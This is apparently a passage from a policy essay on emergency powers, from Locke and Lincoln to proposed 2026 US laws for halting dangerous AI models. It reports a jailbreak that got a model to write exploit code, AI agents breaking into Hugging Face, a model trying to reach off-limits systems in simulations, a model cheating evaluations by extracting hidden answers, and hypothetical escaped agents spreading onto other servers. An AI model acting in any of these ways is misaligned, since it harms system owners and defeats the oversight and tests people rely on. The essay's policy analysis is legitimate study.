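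Gross's extra-legal measures model leaves the law as it is. An official who believes that only an illegal act can protect the public from a grave danger may commit it, but must disclose what she did and admit that it was illegal. The public then approves or punishes her, directly or through its representatives. Gross was writing about violent crises such as wars and terrorist attacks. He reserved the model for truly extraordinary occasions and didn't propose to abolish every other emergency rule.

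Gross illustrates his argument with the example of a bomb in a shopping mall. The police are certain that their prisoner planted it and that only torture will make her reveal where it is. Gross would keep the ban on torture absolute, though he expects the police to break it. He separates the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any available choice is free from serious wrong. An officer who tortures the prisoner and saves a thousand people may have done the right thing in practice, but the torture is still a serious wrong.

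The public can ratify an officer's use of torture in several ways. The legislature may pass an act of indemnity, which protects officials from being sued or prosecuted, or voters may re-elect a leader who has told them what he did. A prosecutor can also decline to bring charges, a jury can acquit, and a president can issue a pardon. These measures may excuse the officer without making torture legal, and the victim might still receive compensation.

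### From Locke to Captain Little

John Locke proposed something similar in the seventeenth century. His *Second Treatise of Government* gave the executive a prerogative, "the Power of doing publick good without a Rule". Because laws can't provide for everything and legislatures are slow, a ruler could act without legal authority, and sometimes against the law, for the public good. Locke thought the people tacitly consented to this. If they decided that the ruler was abusing the prerogative, no judge on earth could help them, and they could only "appeal to Heaven", which meant revolution.

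Gross keeps Locke's permission to break the law but wants the people to consent explicitly to the particular act afterwards, whereas Locke has them consent tacitly and in advance to the power in general. Under Locke's theory, a ruler who uses the prerogative well has done nothing wrong and faces no penalty, and revolution is too drastic a remedy to stop the smaller abuses.

Thomas Jefferson came closer to Gross's view. He bought Louisiana in 1803 although he believed that the constitution gave the federal government no power to do so, and he wanted Congress to ratify the purchase. He compared himself to a guardian who makes a good but unauthorised bargain for a child and has to bear the consequences if the child later disowns it. However, Gross's source for Jefferson's admission that he exceeded his powers is a private letter, so Jefferson fell short of the open disclosure that Gross's model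 requires.

Captain George Little of the US Navy did have to pay for acting illegally. During hostilities with France, Congress had authorised the seizure of ships sailing *to* French ports. President Adams ordered the navy to seize ships sailing *from* them as well, and Little captured a Danish ship sailing from a French port. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that the President's order could not make the capture legal, and Little had to pay damages. Congress reimbursed him in 1807. The law stayed intact, and both Little and the ship's owners were compensated. But he had been following orders, so his case doesn't show that an official would choose to break the law knowing he might be held liable.

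### Lincoln and habeas corpus

In April 1861 a mob in Baltimore attacked Union troops on their way to defend Washington. Abraham Lincoln authorised his commanding general to suspend habeas corpus along the route, so that the army could hold suspected rebels without taking them before a judge. The US constitution allows suspension when public safety requires it during a rebellion or invasion. It doesn't specify who may suspend habeas corpus, though the clause appears among the limits on Congress. In May soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer suspected of destroying railway bridges. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the army to bring him to court, and the army refused. Taney then ruled that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, but Lincoln didn't comply.

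On Gross's model, Lincoln should then have told the country that he had acted illegally and asked it to judge him. Gross quotes Lincoln's message to Congress of 4 July 1861, in which he described measures he had taken "whether strictly legal or not", trusting Congress to ratify them. That passage is about enlarging the army and navy. Lincoln was less willing to admit illegality over habeas corpus. He asked whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted for fear of violating that one, but then denied that he had violated any, since the constitution didn't specify who could suspend the writ. Dyzenhaus wants officials to make legal arguments of this kind, but he would also want them to accept the judge's answer.

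Congress was also slow to ratify what Lincoln had done. In August 1861 it approved his orders about the armed forces and the militia, but it didn't pass an act on habeas corpus and immunity for officials until March 1863. By then the army had made many more arrests.

Lincoln wrote in 1864 that otherwise unconstitutional measures might become lawful if they were indispensable to preserving the nation. Gross rejects this because he thinks necessity can excuse an illegal act but can't make it legal. He concedes that later presidents have found Lincoln's claim more attractive than admitting they acted illegally. A president whose lawyers can argue that he acted legally has little reason to announce that he broke the law, and Gross's model has no way to make him do so.

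### The quarrel between them

Dyzenhaus argues that American academics who tried to adapt the law to the world after the 2001 attacks have ended up supporting Schmitt. This criticism readily applies to Gross, who agrees with Schmitt that general rules presuppose a normal situation and that nobody can list every extreme case beforehand. If officials may act outside the law for this reason, Schmitt seems to have been right that the law can't govern the worst emergencies.

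Gross denies that he has to accept Schmitt's conclusion. Unlike Schmitt's sovereign, who answers to nobody, Gross's official has committed an offence and may go to prison for it. This difference is important but depends on the public, and Gross puts no limit on what the public may ratify. In 1942, when the army was removing Japanese Americans from the Pacific coast, Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's orders, and it didn't apologise until 1988. People whom the majority fears can't expect much protection from a majority vote, whereas a judge could at least have ruled in their favour.

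Gross can reply that the judges didn't. When the Supreme Court upheld the removal in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), Justice Jackson warned in dissent that a military order would probably lapse with the emergency, but that a ruling approving it "lies about like a loaded weapon". The history Dyzenhaus recounts supports Jackson's warning. The majority in *Liversidge* relied on *Halliday*, a 1917 decision upholding detention without trial during the First World War, and the South African judges relied on *Liversidge* when they ruled against Sachs in peacetime.

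Judges can also stretch the law without intending to. Jens Elo Rytter, a Danish law professor writing in the Nordic Journal of European Law (2025), discusses a case that the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2016. Italy had held asylum seekers in overcrowded and dirty conditions during an exceptional influx in 2011. The judges repeated that the ban on inhuman treatment has no exceptions, but they thought it would be artificial to ignore the crisis and concluded that the treatment had not been inhuman. The next government with an overcrowded camp will cite the case, though perhaps a fair judge must always consider the circumstances. *Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism* notes that some critics accuse legislatures of making the exception normal when they write emergency rules, and others accuse judges of doing so when they review emergency powers.

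In "Our Schmittian Administrative Law" (2009), Adrian Vermeule argued that grey holes are unavoidable and called Dyzenhaus's hope of getting rid of them utopian. American law lets an agency with "good cause" skip public consultation on a new rule, and lets judges strike down "arbitrary" decisions. Legislators need vague words like these because they can't foresee every case. In an emergency, judges will apply them more leniently, since no judge wants to be responsible for a disaster.

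Vermeule is probably right that judges will always relax such standards in a crisis, but a relaxed standard still constrains the government if there is a realistic case that the government would lose. The British government lost such a case in 2004. Most of the judges in the House of Lords accepted its view that terrorism had created a public emergency, but they ruled that the emergency could not justify locking up foreign suspects indefinitely while equally dangerous British suspects stayed free. Rytter finds roughly this pattern across European cases, with courts deferring more on the facts of a crisis than on whether a measure is discriminatory or disproportionate, and more on the substance of a decision than on whether the procedure was fair.

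### A regulator who must give reasons

To apply Dyzenhaus's view to the invented AI emergency, suppose that an ordinary statute lets a regulator shut down computers only if she has reasonable grounds to believe that a program running on them threatens serious harm, and only if no milder step would be enough. She receives the company's 40% estimate at hour 12 and issues a shutdown order at hour 13, with a page of reasons. At hour 14 a hospital goes to court.

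Posner and Vermeule's judge would dismiss the case. Dyzenhaus's judge would ask why the regulator believed the company's estimate, why she didn't just disconnect the intensive care ward's machines from the network, and why she exempted a bank but not the hospital. If Rytter is right, the judge will probably accept the 40%, which he could hardly check by evening anyway. But he doesn't need to understand AI to see that the regulator never considered disconnecting the ward. He can leave the order in force and give her until midnight to decide that point, so his review doesn't delay the shutdown.

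A few words in the statute could take this control away. If the statute let the regulator act whenever *in her opinion* there was a threat, the judge would be in the position of the *Liversidge* majority, and the hospital would be in a grey hole. The hospital would be in a black hole if the statute forbade courts to question her orders.

On day 75 the regulator still needs reasonable grounds, so the burden of proof is on her. If she has searched only half the machines and found agents on several of them last week, the judge may let her finish. Otherwise he should lift the order.

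Gross could object that this statute does not expire. After the crisis, another regulator might use it against a program that leaks embarrassing government documents, and call the leaks a serious harm. An emergency regime would at least require someone to declare a new emergency first. Dyzenhaus's approach depends entirely on a judge noticing that the power is no longer being used for its original purpose, and in South Africa most judges did not.

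### Acting without authority at 40%

Now suppose no statute covers the case. An engineer at the company that owns the servers has the password to shut them down, but no right to use it without her employer's consent. She shuts them down at hour 13 and announces that she acted without authority. The hospital sues her, and a prosecutor opens an investigation. Gross wrote about public officials, so applying his model to her is a stretch, but a legislature could indemnify her as it could an official.

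The police in Gross's example were certain about the bomb, but she puts the chance that the agents would spread at only 40%. Suppose, for simplicity, that people later learn whether the agents would have spread, and that the chance they forgive her is 90% if the agents would have spread and 30% if they wouldn't have. Her chance of punishment is then 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 46%. If she had been 95% sure of the danger, it would have been 13%.

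Her incentives therefore differ from the public's. If the spread of the agents would do ten times as much harm as the shutdown, the shutdown is clearly worthwhile at 40%. But she alone bears the punishment, while everyone shares the benefit. Gross says officials may act illegally even when they are unsure of ratification, if the stakes are high enough. The stakes here are high for the country, but many sensible people would leave the machines running if they had a 46% chance of going to prison for turning them off.

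The legislature could reduce this problem by promising to judge her on what she knew at hour 12. It would then ask whether the estimate was honest and whether the shutdown was a reasonable response to it. Dyzenhaus's judge would ask the regulator similar questions on the first evening.

Some fear of punishment is useful, though. If ten engineers have the password and their estimates of the danger range from 15% to 80%, the most alarmed may act alone, and she is also the one most likely to have overestimated it. The risk of prison gives her a reason to call a colleague first. This deterrent disappears if she is sure that someone else will pay. Gross notes that the American government almost always covers the damages when people sue federal officials for violating their constitutional rights. But Andrew Jackson, who jailed a judge in New Orleans in 1815, paid a $1,000 fine and waited twenty-nine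 years for Congress to refund it. A level of risk between these two might stop a reckless engineer without stopping a careful one, but it will be hard to find, because careful people tend to worry more about prison.

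## Who could stop a dangerous AI model under the American orders and bills of 2026

In June 2026 the American government made a company withdraw an AI model three days after its release. No statute dealt with dangerous AI models, so officials used their power over exports. Since then, members of Congress and outside groups have proposed laws on who may stop a model, on what evidence and for how long.

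### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

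At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The order required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, mentions reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

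Officials feared a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Someone might use the same method to prepare a cyberattack.

The government published no reasons. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to the Atlantic Council, an anonymous White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that if every model were recalled over such a narrow jailbreak,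 nearly all new releases in the industry would stop.

Anthropic had an interest in saying that its product was safe. Its first statement also left out the exploit code, which the company didn't describe until 30 June. But other people can check its main claim. It reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and a competitor's Kimi K2.7. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. The government may have known something that the Amazon report didn't contain, but outsiders can't credit it with evidence they have never seen.

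The order ended after Anthropic and the government made a deal. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after nineteen days. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council points out that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next company can't use them to learn what to expect.

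It's also unclear who made the finding. The Commerce Department has its own team for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the order probably didn't rest on a finding by the government's own specialists.

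Posner and Vermeule's theory comes closest to describing these events. The executive acted within hours, without needing approval from Congress or a court. Commerce didn't need a declared emergency, because a permanent statute has authorized export controls since 2018. But Posner and Vermeule defended deference to the executive on the ground that it knows more than others, and here it relied at least partly on one company's report about another company's product. In June the developer, which was the best-informed party and had the most to lose, denied the danger, whereas the developer in the hypothetical emergency warns the government.

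The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the June order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Export controls usually target particular uses, such as building a weapon. The June order named no forbidden use and cut off a class of people from an entire service, though most of them were presumably using it for harmless tasks such as writing emails.

### A voluntary review with secret rules

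Ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was less strict. It directed agencies to design a framework by 1 August under which developers could let the government examine their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, would use classified tests to determine which models the framework covered.

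The review is voluntary because a president can't impose new duties on companies without a statute. A company might still hesitate to refuse. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that developers have cooperated because they expect to be worse off if they resist. After June, a developer that declines the review knows that the Commerce Department can take its model off the market in an evening.

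The White House decided to keep the framework secret and still hadn't published it by mid-October, when the policy analyst Adam Conner discussed it in the online journal Lawfare. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats the arrangement as a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers and who may see its rules.

There is good reason to keep some of this secret, because attackers who knew exactly which tests the government ran could look for dangers that the tests miss. But De Mooy observes that the thresholds that matter to companies in export rules, such as encryption key length, have long been public, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. A developer could likewise know which abilities put its model under review without seeing the test questions.

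The time limit is also vague. OpenAI, another developer, released GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks before a wider launch. De Mooy says the episode showed that nobody had defined when the thirty days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out. Like a sunset clause, her proposed rule would let the company release the model when time is up, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Without such a rule, the government could hold back a model by not finishing its review, and never have to claim that the model was dangerous.

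### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July. Most of it concerns safety plans, audits and reports, but Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

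The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". To count as catastrophic, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available.
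- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill uses "imminent" more broadly than usual. The word normally describes harm that is about to happen, but the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Only the *risk* has to be present or impending, and the disaster may still be far away. Under a literal reading, a model that has a material chance of helping someone build a weapon next year meets the trigger today. A court might read more urgency into the word, but the definition gives it little reason to. The bill also doesn't give a percentage for "material". The 40% in the invented emergency would surely be enough if the possible harm were large, but the bill leaves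 open whether 2% would be.

The Secretary makes the finding, which must give the facts and main reasons in writing, and signs the order. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary would appoint, but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. So one person would find the facts, invoke the power and use it, which Rossiter wanted to prevent.

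A technical assessment is required only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one. This creates an unfortunate incentive to publish no methods, because the Secretary can then sign a final order without any technical assessment. The secrecy around the June framework suggests that some officials would be comfortable with that.

The bill gives outsiders a role in warning of danger. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to examine their safety work. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a verifier who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Roman Senate similarly warned when the republic needed a dictator, but the consuls couldn't appoint one without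 the Senate's approval, whereas the Secretary can ignore a verifier's warning or act without one.

### Nineteen days under section 8

The Secretary can issue two kinds of order under section 8. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires the full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time on a fresh finding. The Secretary must rescind either kind once the risk has passed.

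If the bill had been law on 12 June and the Secretary had served a provisional order on Anthropic, he would first have had to give the company a chance to fix the problem and be heard, or explain in writing why there was no time. He would also have had to state the preliminary basis for the order and the criteria for lifting it, and send a copy to committees of Congress within three days. Anthropic could have applied for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have had to show all the information he had relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. This would have been a big improvement for Anthropic, whose main complaint was that it had received only verbal evidence.

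But the Secretary would have had 30 days to decide after receiving the application. If Anthropic had applied on the first evening, it might have waited until 12 July for an answer, and the real order had ended by then. The Secretary may also choose the officer who conducts the hearing. Until there is a final order, section 8 forbids any court to review a provisional one, except for claims that the section or the Secretary's authority violates the constitution. A judge therefore could not have considered whether the Secretary had used the power sensibly.

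Under the bill, the public would have learned little more than it did, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind an order, but not provisional orders. A provisional order that lapsed could leave no public document.

Dyzenhaus would see the first 45 days as close to a legal black hole, because the law itself keeps the courts out. But the exclusion is temporary, and the company gets reasons and evidence. After that, a federal court in Washington can set aside a final order if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Vermeule expects judges to apply such words leniently in an emergency, but a written finding would still give them something to test. If it said that no other public model could write a certain exploit, and the company showed that five could, a judge could see the problem without technical training.

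It is harder to say whether the Amazon jailbreak would have met the trigger. The definition covers help with a cyber weapon only if the help isn't publicly available, and Anthropic could have argued that other public models gave the same help. The government could have replied that another clause excludes public information only if it is available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly capable AI model. The drafters may have wanted to stop companies from using each other's leaky models as an excuse. Even then, the government would have had to connect a small set of software flaws with 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

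### Who else might sign

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop a dangerous AI model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, also introduced their bill on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

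This bill is triggered by an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act is triggered by a risk. An incident is easier to prove, because investigators can examine logs and damaged machines. But waiting for one means accepting the first accident, which for some dangers may do the most harm. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. That breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have covered it.

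The Atlantic Council's plan would divide the work between two Commerce Department offices. CAISI would examine the model, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict it only on CAISI's written finding. Congress would receive a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The division follows Rossiter's idea that the body that identifies an emergency shouldn't also hold the emergency power. However, both offices answer to the same Secretary, who could press CAISI for a particular finding. The plan's threshold is also very high. If harm must already be broad and ongoing, nobody could act on a 40% chance that it will spread.

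The table sets out the arrangements whose time limits differ most.

| Arrangement | Who makes the finding | Trigger | Who signs | How long it lasts | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 order, June 2026 | Unnamed officials | None published | Commerce Department | No published limit; it lasted 19 days | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Commerce Secretary, as a preliminary determination | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Up to 45 days | Commerce Secretary |
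| FRONTIER Act, final order | Commerce Secretary, in writing | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 90 days, with no limit on renewals | Commerce Secretary or a federal court |
| Atlantic Council's proposal | CAISI, in writing | Broad, ongoing harm | Bureau of Industry and Security | 30 days, renewable on new evidence | An appeal process that Congress would define |

Anthropic has proposed a draft that would require an order from a federal judge. In June, it had already accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set up a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Getting a judge's order needn't be slow, since judges approve search warrants at night, often after hearing only from the police. Of the proposals, this is the closest to Dyzenhaus's view, because the government has to persuade an independent person before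 it can act. Requiring a judge's order may still be right even though a company that the government has just shut down will naturally favour more hurdles. The proposal's weakness is that a judge who hears only one side at night can't test the technical evidence much better than the Commerce Secretary can.

The Cato Institute, which criticised Senator Sanders for calling AI an emergency, proposes that a state governor should need an independent technical finding to act, and that the state legislature should have to ratify the action within about 14 days. This is almost the compromise that Rossiter suggested for the President and Congress, with technical experts added. The main difficulty is that if the dangerous model runs in data centres in four states, one governor can't stop it, and four governors may reach different conclusions from the same finding.

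Other groups also want an emergency power, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy organisation, and Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Leadership Now Project's plan as including government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

Most of the federal proposals fit Ferejohn and Pasquino's legislative model, since they rely on an ordinary statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the Secretary used the full 45 days and then issued a final order, that order would last until day 135. Two renewals would extend it to day 315, and a third would extend it past the end of the first year. Congress would receive a copy of each renewal, but to overturn one, it would have to pass a new law, which the President could veto.

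None of the proposals follows Gross's model, which isn't surprising, because a bill could hardly authorise officials to break the law.

### "Including the President"

Section 8 is the only means by which any federal officer, "including the President", may limit a developer's work on a frontier model on the ground that the work presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute can authorize such a limit unless it expressly refers to section 8. If an official issues an order on any other authority, the order is unenforceable and the developer can sue.

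The bill is written to close every other federal route, but only for orders that rest "in whole or in substantial part" on this ground. An official could restrict a model for another reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign army. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger. A company that received a similar letter under the new law would have to show what the government's hidden reason was before it could use the clause.

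The limit would also give officials who dislike deadlines and hearings a reason to describe a danger as smaller than they believe it to be. If the President thinks that a model might kill a thousand people, he has to leave the matter to the Commerce Secretary and section 8, but if he thinks that it will cause $10 million of damage, the clause doesn't apply and he can use whatever other powers he has. Legislators could avoid this by extending the clause to any restriction based on what the model might do.

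Congress can probably bind the President in this way, at least in most cases. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the expressed will of Congress, because he can then rely only on powers that the constitution gives him and Congress can't take away. A president might still claim such a power if agents of a runaway model were attacking military networks. The claim would be much weaker if the only evidence were a jailbreak that got a model to find a few bugs.

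The clause matters less than its wording suggests, because the Secretary of Commerce works for the President, who can dismiss him. The President can therefore tell the Secretary whether to sign a finding that would stop a model. The clause would still change the procedure by requiring a signed finding with reasons, which would start a time limit.

*Political Theology* implies that the clause would fail in the only cases that interested Schmitt. If the Secretary refused to sign, the President could still telephone the company and order it to shut the model down. If the engineers obeyed, the President would have decided, and the clause would have made no difference. Schmitt would be right about that telephone call, but the engineers are more likely to obey a president whose order is lawful than one whose order their own lawyers call unenforceable. The clause can't guarantee who would win such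 a dispute, but it gives the company a lawful reason to refuse, and the company may be the only party able to carry out the order.

The clause would be more useful in a law that made Congress approve each extension of an emergency, because such a requirement achieves little if a president can get the same power from another statute without any votes. But section 8 lets the Secretary renew an order for years without asking Congress. The clause would then stop the executive from bypassing a procedure that the executive itself controls, while Congress would have no role beyond reading what it is sent.

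The clause applies only to federal officers, so it doesn't bind state governors. But another part of the bill might hamper them, because as introduced it forbids states to impose new duties on developers in matters such as outside testing and incident reports. A state that adopted Cato's plan would need an independent technical finding, but its experts might have no right to see the model.

### The agents on other people's servers

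At hour 12 of the invented emergency, the Commerce Secretary could use section 8 to stop the developer from training or using the model. That might prevent more agents from escaping, but those that had already escaped would keep running. An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It wouldn't bind a server company whose machines the agents had invaded, because that company isn't knowingly acting with the developer or its affiliates.

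The Secretary would therefore need another law to have the machines switched off. The exclusivity clause probably wouldn't prevent this, since it protects a developer's own work on a model and not escaped copies. But section 8 doesn't provide the power either, so the government would have to look for a statute written for another purpose, as on 12 June. A court might stretch "internal use" to cover escaped agents, though they are outside the company and it isn't using them.

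The AI Kill Switch Act might not apply to this case either, because the developer hasn't offered the model to anyone. Even if it did, the company could wait 15 days before reporting the incident. By then the agents would have had 30 times as long to spread as they had by hour 12. The judge's order that Anthropic proposes and the governor's order that Cato proposes could in principle cover the server company, if the drafters thought to include it.

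On day 75, the developer could be under a final section 8 order. The provisional order would have ended by day 45, and a final order, if the Secretary then issued one, would run to about day 135. The developer could apply to have it lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary would have to lift it if the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but the bill doesn't specify what he should assume when nobody can find an agent or prove that none remain. The burden of proof would clearly fall on him only at the next renewal, when he would have to make a new finding based on the facts at that time.

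### The position in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and a September copy of the record lists no further action. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a supporter of the bill, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte and described the bill as imperfect but able to pass.

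Trahan has since been rewriting it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she released a new summary on 19 November under which states could keep laws stricter than the federal one. She hasn't released the full text, so it isn't clear whether section 8 will survive unchanged. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, when any bill that hasn't passed will have to start again.

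The next Congress will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. These are large enough to pass a bill, though Senate rules would normally require four Republican votes to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so at least eleven Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. A law that lets President Trump stop a dangerous model only through section 8 will therefore probably need his signature. Until such a law exists, the Commerce Department can use export controls again, as it did in June, without publishing a finding or setting an end date for the order.

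## Who can tell that an AI system has become an emergency

Before anyone can sign an order against an AI system or vote on an emergency, somebody has to notice that the system has become dangerous. Schmitt thought that no rule written in advance could identify an emergency. The sponsors of the American bills assume the opposite, since written triggers are useful only if people can recognise the danger. Posner and Vermeule assume that the executive knows more about the danger than judges and legislators do. In 2026 a developer had to apply its own written definition of a dangerous model. In the same year, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and their developer was slow to realise it.

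### A threshold that OpenAI wrote in advance

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes levels of dangerous ability and the precautions that the company will take when a model reaches them. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, well before its models came near the higher levels. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level, which is above High, if it meets either of these conditions:

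- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and assessments by experts. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model the company considered Critical.

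This counts against Schmitt's claim about rules. OpenAI described a danger before any of its models posed it, and its staff later recognised the danger from that description.

Applying the definition still took judgment, because it doesn't specify how many systems are "many" or how well defended they must be. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some answers in training. It therefore built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also set Astra to work on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI based its finding on all these results. Using judgment in this way doesn't make OpenAI sovereign, any more than deciding what counts as reasonable care makes a traffic court sovereign.

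OpenAI used two standards of proof. It began the precautions when it could not rule out the danger, and it made the formal finding only when it believed the danger was real. Legislators could similarly let a weak finding permit brief, easily reversed measures and require a strong one for lasting measures. The FRONTIER Act's provisional and final orders have a similar structure, though the bill doesn't say how sure the Secretary must be to issue either.

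OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests, made the finding and then decided that its safeguards were good enough to release the model. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, so the finding was not obviously self-serving. But OpenAI also sells the model to people who defend computer systems, so it may have been happy to announce how good the model is at finding flaws.

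### Dangerous ability and dangerous events

If a legislature had used OpenAI's Critical level as the trigger for an emergency, the attack on Hugging Face in July would not have triggered one, but Astra would have in September. Two OpenAI models carried out the attack. OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and had not designated the other, an internal research model, as Critical. Astra, which was not involved in the attack, did reach the Critical level. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after making that finding, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

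OpenAI's tests suggest that releasing Astra, the more capable model, could be reasonable. In a simulation based on the July attack, the company gave the models the hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public version's safeguards, tried to break into off-limits parts of the system in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. These are the developer's own results, and a model may behave differently outside a simulation, but they show that a more capable model can be better behaved.

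A capability threshold like OpenAI's determines how strong the safeguards should be, just as a building's height determines how many fire exits it needs. OpenAI never meant its threshold to be used for declaring emergencies. An emergency trigger has to identify something closer to a fire. But legislators can't make the trigger depend only on harmful events, because the first one could be the worst.

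### Three measurements of one model

A trigger could use a number instead of vague words. But when METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got three very different results (METR, 2026).

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. Researchers record how long skilled people need for various software tasks. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people four hours, its horizon is four hours. The measure gives some idea of how much work a model could do on its own.

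GPT-5.6 Sol kept cheating. It exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the instructions ruled out, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
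|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

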